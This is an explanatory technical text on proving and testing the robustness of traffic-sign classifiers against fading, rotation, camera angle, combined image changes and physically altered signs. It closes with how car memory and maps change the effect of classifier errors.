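Fading and blur change an image along a straight line in image space, as brightness and contrast do, so an ordinary verifier can handle them. Verifying the covered square takes 676 separate proofs. The formulas also simplify real conditions. For example, red paint may fade faster than black, and modelling that would need a separate t for each colour.

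No short formula describes rain on a windscreen, because each drop has its own position and shape and bends the light coming through it. Developers can instead train a network to imitate such changes in an image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for lighting, using the ten largest classes of German signs and a learned model that turns dark pictures into bright ones. Ordinary classifiers identified about half of the signs correctly after the change from night to day, and training with the learned model improved accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent. These accuracies were measured, not proved, and even the improved classifiers misread a large share of the signs.

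### Rotating a sign by up to three degrees

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but it is harder to verify than fading because of how software redraws a rotated picture. For each pixel in the new picture, the software rotates the pixel's position backwards to find the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four nearest pixels, weighted by closeness.

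Consider a pixel 30 places to the right of the centre of a 64-by-64 crop. Rotating by θ moves its look-up position vertically by s = 30 · sin θ pixels and hardly at all horizontally. The pixel is white, with a value of 0.9, and the next row in that direction belongs to a horizontal black line one pixel thick, with a value of 0.1. The new value is then

The value is 0.9 − 0.8 · s when s is at most 1, and 0.1 + 0.8 · (s − 1) when s is between 1 and 2.

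| Angle | Shift s | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1° | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1.91° | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2° | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| 3° | 1.57 | 0.56 |

The pixel darkens as the line passes over it and then brightens again. The sine is almost linear over such a small angle, so interpolation causes nearly all the difficulty. It puts a kink in the curve whenever the look-up position crosses a row or column.

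A verifier needs straight lines above and below this curve. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe a fast way to find them. They belong to the Airbus and ONERA group behind the runway-box proofs. The lower line takes three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a few sample angles and choose the line that lies as close as possible below them. For 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, this is 0.825 − 0.344 · θ. It isn't a valid bound yet, because at 1.91 degrees it gives 0.17 and the pixel's value is 0.10.
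2. Limit how fast the gap between curve and line can change (a Lipschitz constant). The pixel changes by at most 0.42 per degree and the line by 0.34, so the gap changes by at most 0.76.
3. Cut the range of angles into short pieces, measure the gap in the middle of each, and subtract the most it could fall before the end of the piece. Then lower the line by the worst result.

With 30 pieces, the line moves down by 0.102, and with 300 by 0.072. The smallest shift that would make it valid is 0.068.

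The upper line works the same way, and the software repeats this for every pixel. Since all the lines depend on the same θ, the verifier accounts for the pixels turning together. But there is a gap between the lines, which at 1.91 degrees allows this pixel any value from 0.07 to 0.68, and each pixel can vary independently within its own gap. Splitting the angles into one-degree intervals removes most of the gap, because the curve is nearly straight between 0 and 1 degree and has its kink near the end of the next interval.

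For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, Cohen and colleagues proved 86 per cent of the images robust when they divided the range into six-degree intervals, and 98 per cent with one-degree intervals. The second figure matches the network's accuracy on unrotated images. The one-degree version took 0.4 seconds per image on a graphics processor, against 211 seconds for an older tool on an ordinary processor. On a harder collection of small photographs with many classes, the method certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The published tests do not include road signs.

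### When the camera turns

A passing car sees a sign from the side more often than it sees one that leans. From the side, the nearer edge looks taller than the farther one, and working out where each point lands requires dividing by distance. For a flat surface such as a sign, the rule that connects two views is a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the line-fitting method to it. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new picture takes its value from column

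u₀ = c + f · [f · sin ψ + (u − c) · cos ψ] / [f · cos ψ − (u − c) · sin ψ],

where c is the central column and f the focal length in pixels. The denominator could reach zero only at angles of 72 degrees or more, so small turns cause no trouble.

Durand and colleagues applied the method to networks from the verification competition, using 100 images from each collection. The table gives the percentage of cases they proved robust.

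| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along x, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Shift along y, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along z, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The column of zeros may partly reflect how hard these proofs are. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the sign problems, out of at most 600. On the rest, a failed proof doesn't always mean that a real camera angle fools the network, because the counterexample may lie in the slack between the bounding lines and match no actual view. The competition's sign networks are also binarized, which makes them unusually hard to verify. Five degrees is a wide range to cover in a single proof; for the digits, the share of problems proved fell from 76 per cent for turns of up to 1 degree to 25 per cent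 at 5 degrees and none at 10.

Rotating the image exposes areas beyond its original edge, which the software filled with black. Filling them with mirrored image content instead did not change the result for signs, so the suspicion that the black border itself confused the sign networks was wrong.

Binarization probably isn't the whole explanation either. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on LARD to judge whether a runway is visible. They certified it on 16 per cent of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and on 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

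### The German tests of 2021

Five years earlier, verifiers could do much less, and a study involving Germany's Federal Office for Information Security relied on testing. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on the German signs. One started from a large network already trained on general photographs and reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. The other was smaller, learned only from signs and reached 97.4 per cent.

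The image changes tested fall into four families: random noise, deliberately chosen pixel changes, geometric changes (rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and blurring), and colour changes such as brightness, contrast and hue. Two additional changes are specific to roads. One is a sticker on the sign, and the other is uneven brightness, which makes some parts of the picture lighter and others darker.

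Their robustness score is the share of images, among those the network classifies correctly when unaltered, for which no tested version of the change produced a wrong label. Because the search may miss failures, the score can only overstate robustness, whereas a verifier's count of proofs can only understate it.

Both networks scored at least 93.9 per cent for random noise, rotation and simple colour changes. The smaller network withstood small worst-case changes to all the pixels on only about half of its images, and the more accurate network on virtually none. Uneven changes in brightness were much more harmful than even ones, and the scores for stickers were very low. From the failures, the team also identified conditions that caused them, such as direct sunlight.

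The good rotation scores are consistent with the zeros of 2026, because both German networks were trained on images rotated by up to 15 degrees and neither was binarized. Berghoff and colleagues link a network's strengths partly to the image changes used in its training. They also expected carmakers' networks, trained with far more resources, to do better.

All these findings come from tests. The study discusses proof only as a goal, because the verification methods of the time did not scale to such networks and mostly covered pixel changes. Its authors warned that a proof about pixel noise could create false confidence if nobody tested other kinds of changes.

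### Several changes at once

A faded sign in fog, seen through a dirty windscreen, combines at least three changes to the image. Berghoff and colleagues tested changes in pairs. The score was 94.7 per cent when they shifted the image and 93.0 per cent when they scaled it, but 85.5 per cent when they did both. If failures under the two changes were independent, the combined score would have been about 88 per cent.

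Three types of change at six levels each (including "none") give 216 combinations, and four types give 1,296. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) runs only the combinations with at most two changes present and trains a simple model to predict the results for the rest. With three types, it runs 91 combinations and predicts 125.

The method was tested on five tasks, including a classifier of German traffic signs with 97.6 per cent accuracy. The sign images were darkened, blurred, overexposed or corrupted by video transmission errors. Across the five tasks, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The predictions are accurate enough to identify the combinations that need attention, but far too coarse to support a failure rate.

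Arif and colleagues' score is less strict than the German one because it tests only one altered version of each image at each level and reports average accuracy. An image can therefore pass at levels 2 and 3 but fail, undetected, halfway between them. They suggest using their method to find worrying regions, then examining selected ones with a verifier. They also estimate image quality so that users can exclude combinations that make a picture unrecognisable, since failing to classify a black rectangle does not show a defect in the classifier.

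### Proving which pixels are enough

The sticker results raise the question of which parts of a sign the classifier depends on. Most explanation tools produce a heat map with no guarantees. A verified explanation is a set of pixels S with a proof that no permitted change to the other pixels can alter the label as long as the pixels in S keep their original values. The set of all pixels trivially qualifies, so the aim is to find a small set.

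*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search with linear bounds from CROWN. The bounds give the correct class's guaranteed lead over each rival class, and how much of that lead each pixel could remove if it were free to change. Suppose "speed limit 30" leads "speed limit 80" by 5, and three pixels could each remove 2. Any two of them can be freed together, but freeing all three could remove 6 and change the label. Testing the pixels one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. The software frees as many pixels as it can without letting their combined effect erase the lead over any rival, recalculates the bounds and repeats. An exact verifier can then check the pixels that remain.

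The noise limit for the road signs was 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table compares the final results with those of VERIX+, an earlier method.

| Sign classifier | Pixels, VERIX+ | Time | Pixels, FAME with exact check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The new method was faster on both but gave smaller explanations on only one. If the crops are 32 by 32 pixels, a common size for small sign classifiers, each explanation covers about a third of the image.

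The averages exclude images that are already robust, for which the explanation would be the empty set. On the other images, an average of a third of the pixels must be held fixed before the label is safe from changes of 2.5 grey levels in the rest. A large explanation is therefore mainly a sign of fragility and does not show that the network uses only a third of the sign. An explanation is also not unique. Removing any pixel from it breaks the proof, but a different, smaller set may exist.

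The position of the pixels can still be useful to an engineer. If the proof fails whenever the sky behind the sign is allowed to change, the classifier is sensitive to a background that should not matter. But the proof doesn't show that the classifier would still recognise the sign with everything outside S covered up, because it only covers changes of up to 2.5 grey levels, and a sticker changes pixels by far more.

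### Altered signs and cars on sale

Researchers have shown since 2017 that deliberately altering a physical sign can make a neural network miss it or detect a sign that isn't there. Most of these demonstrations used academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published methods for hiding a sign also work on four car models from 2023 and 2024.

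In the original papers, alterations designed using one academic model also fooled a different one in 51.6 per cent of cases on average. In tests on four cars, 2 of 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.7 per cent. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three repetitions. That car read its altered speed-limit signs correctly every time. The average describes none of the four cars well, and a carmaker can't infer from it how its own model would do.

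The team tested in mild conditions, driving at 8 kilometres an hour on a car-park roof on sunny afternoons, so a car had more than 20 seconds to read a sign from 50 metres away. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would have less than four. The alterations were also not designed for these cars, so the low success rate does not show that the cars are secure.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low rate is that cars keep signs in memory. They held a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign with its position and discard it only after passing that position.

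### What a classifier error does in a car

When a car remembers the signs it detects, its error rate can differ greatly from the classifier's error rate on single images. If the classifier has a 50 per cent chance of missing a sign on each look, the car will miss it in all ten looks only about once in a thousand times, provided the misses are independent, which is unlikely when faded paint or a sticker causes them. But a single false detection is enough for the car to remember a sign that does not exist, so a false detection rate of 1 per cent per look produces a false sign in almost 10 per cent of groups of ten looks. A developer who tunes a classifier on single images could easily reduce the kind of error that matters less once the car combines several looks.

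A digital map helps most with permanent signs. If the classifier reads a faded 30 sign as an 80 and the map records 30, the car can keep the lower value. At roadworks, the map is likely to be out of date, and a car that gave the map priority over the camera would ignore a correctly read temporary limit. Always choosing the lower value would avoid that, but the car would then slow down unnecessarily whenever the classifier misread a limit as too low. With a good map, the classifier's accuracy on temporary signs therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

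The driver is the last check on the system and can override it under the EU's speed-assistance rules. But the three cars that recognized speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign. By then the driver has to compare the display with their memory of the sign.
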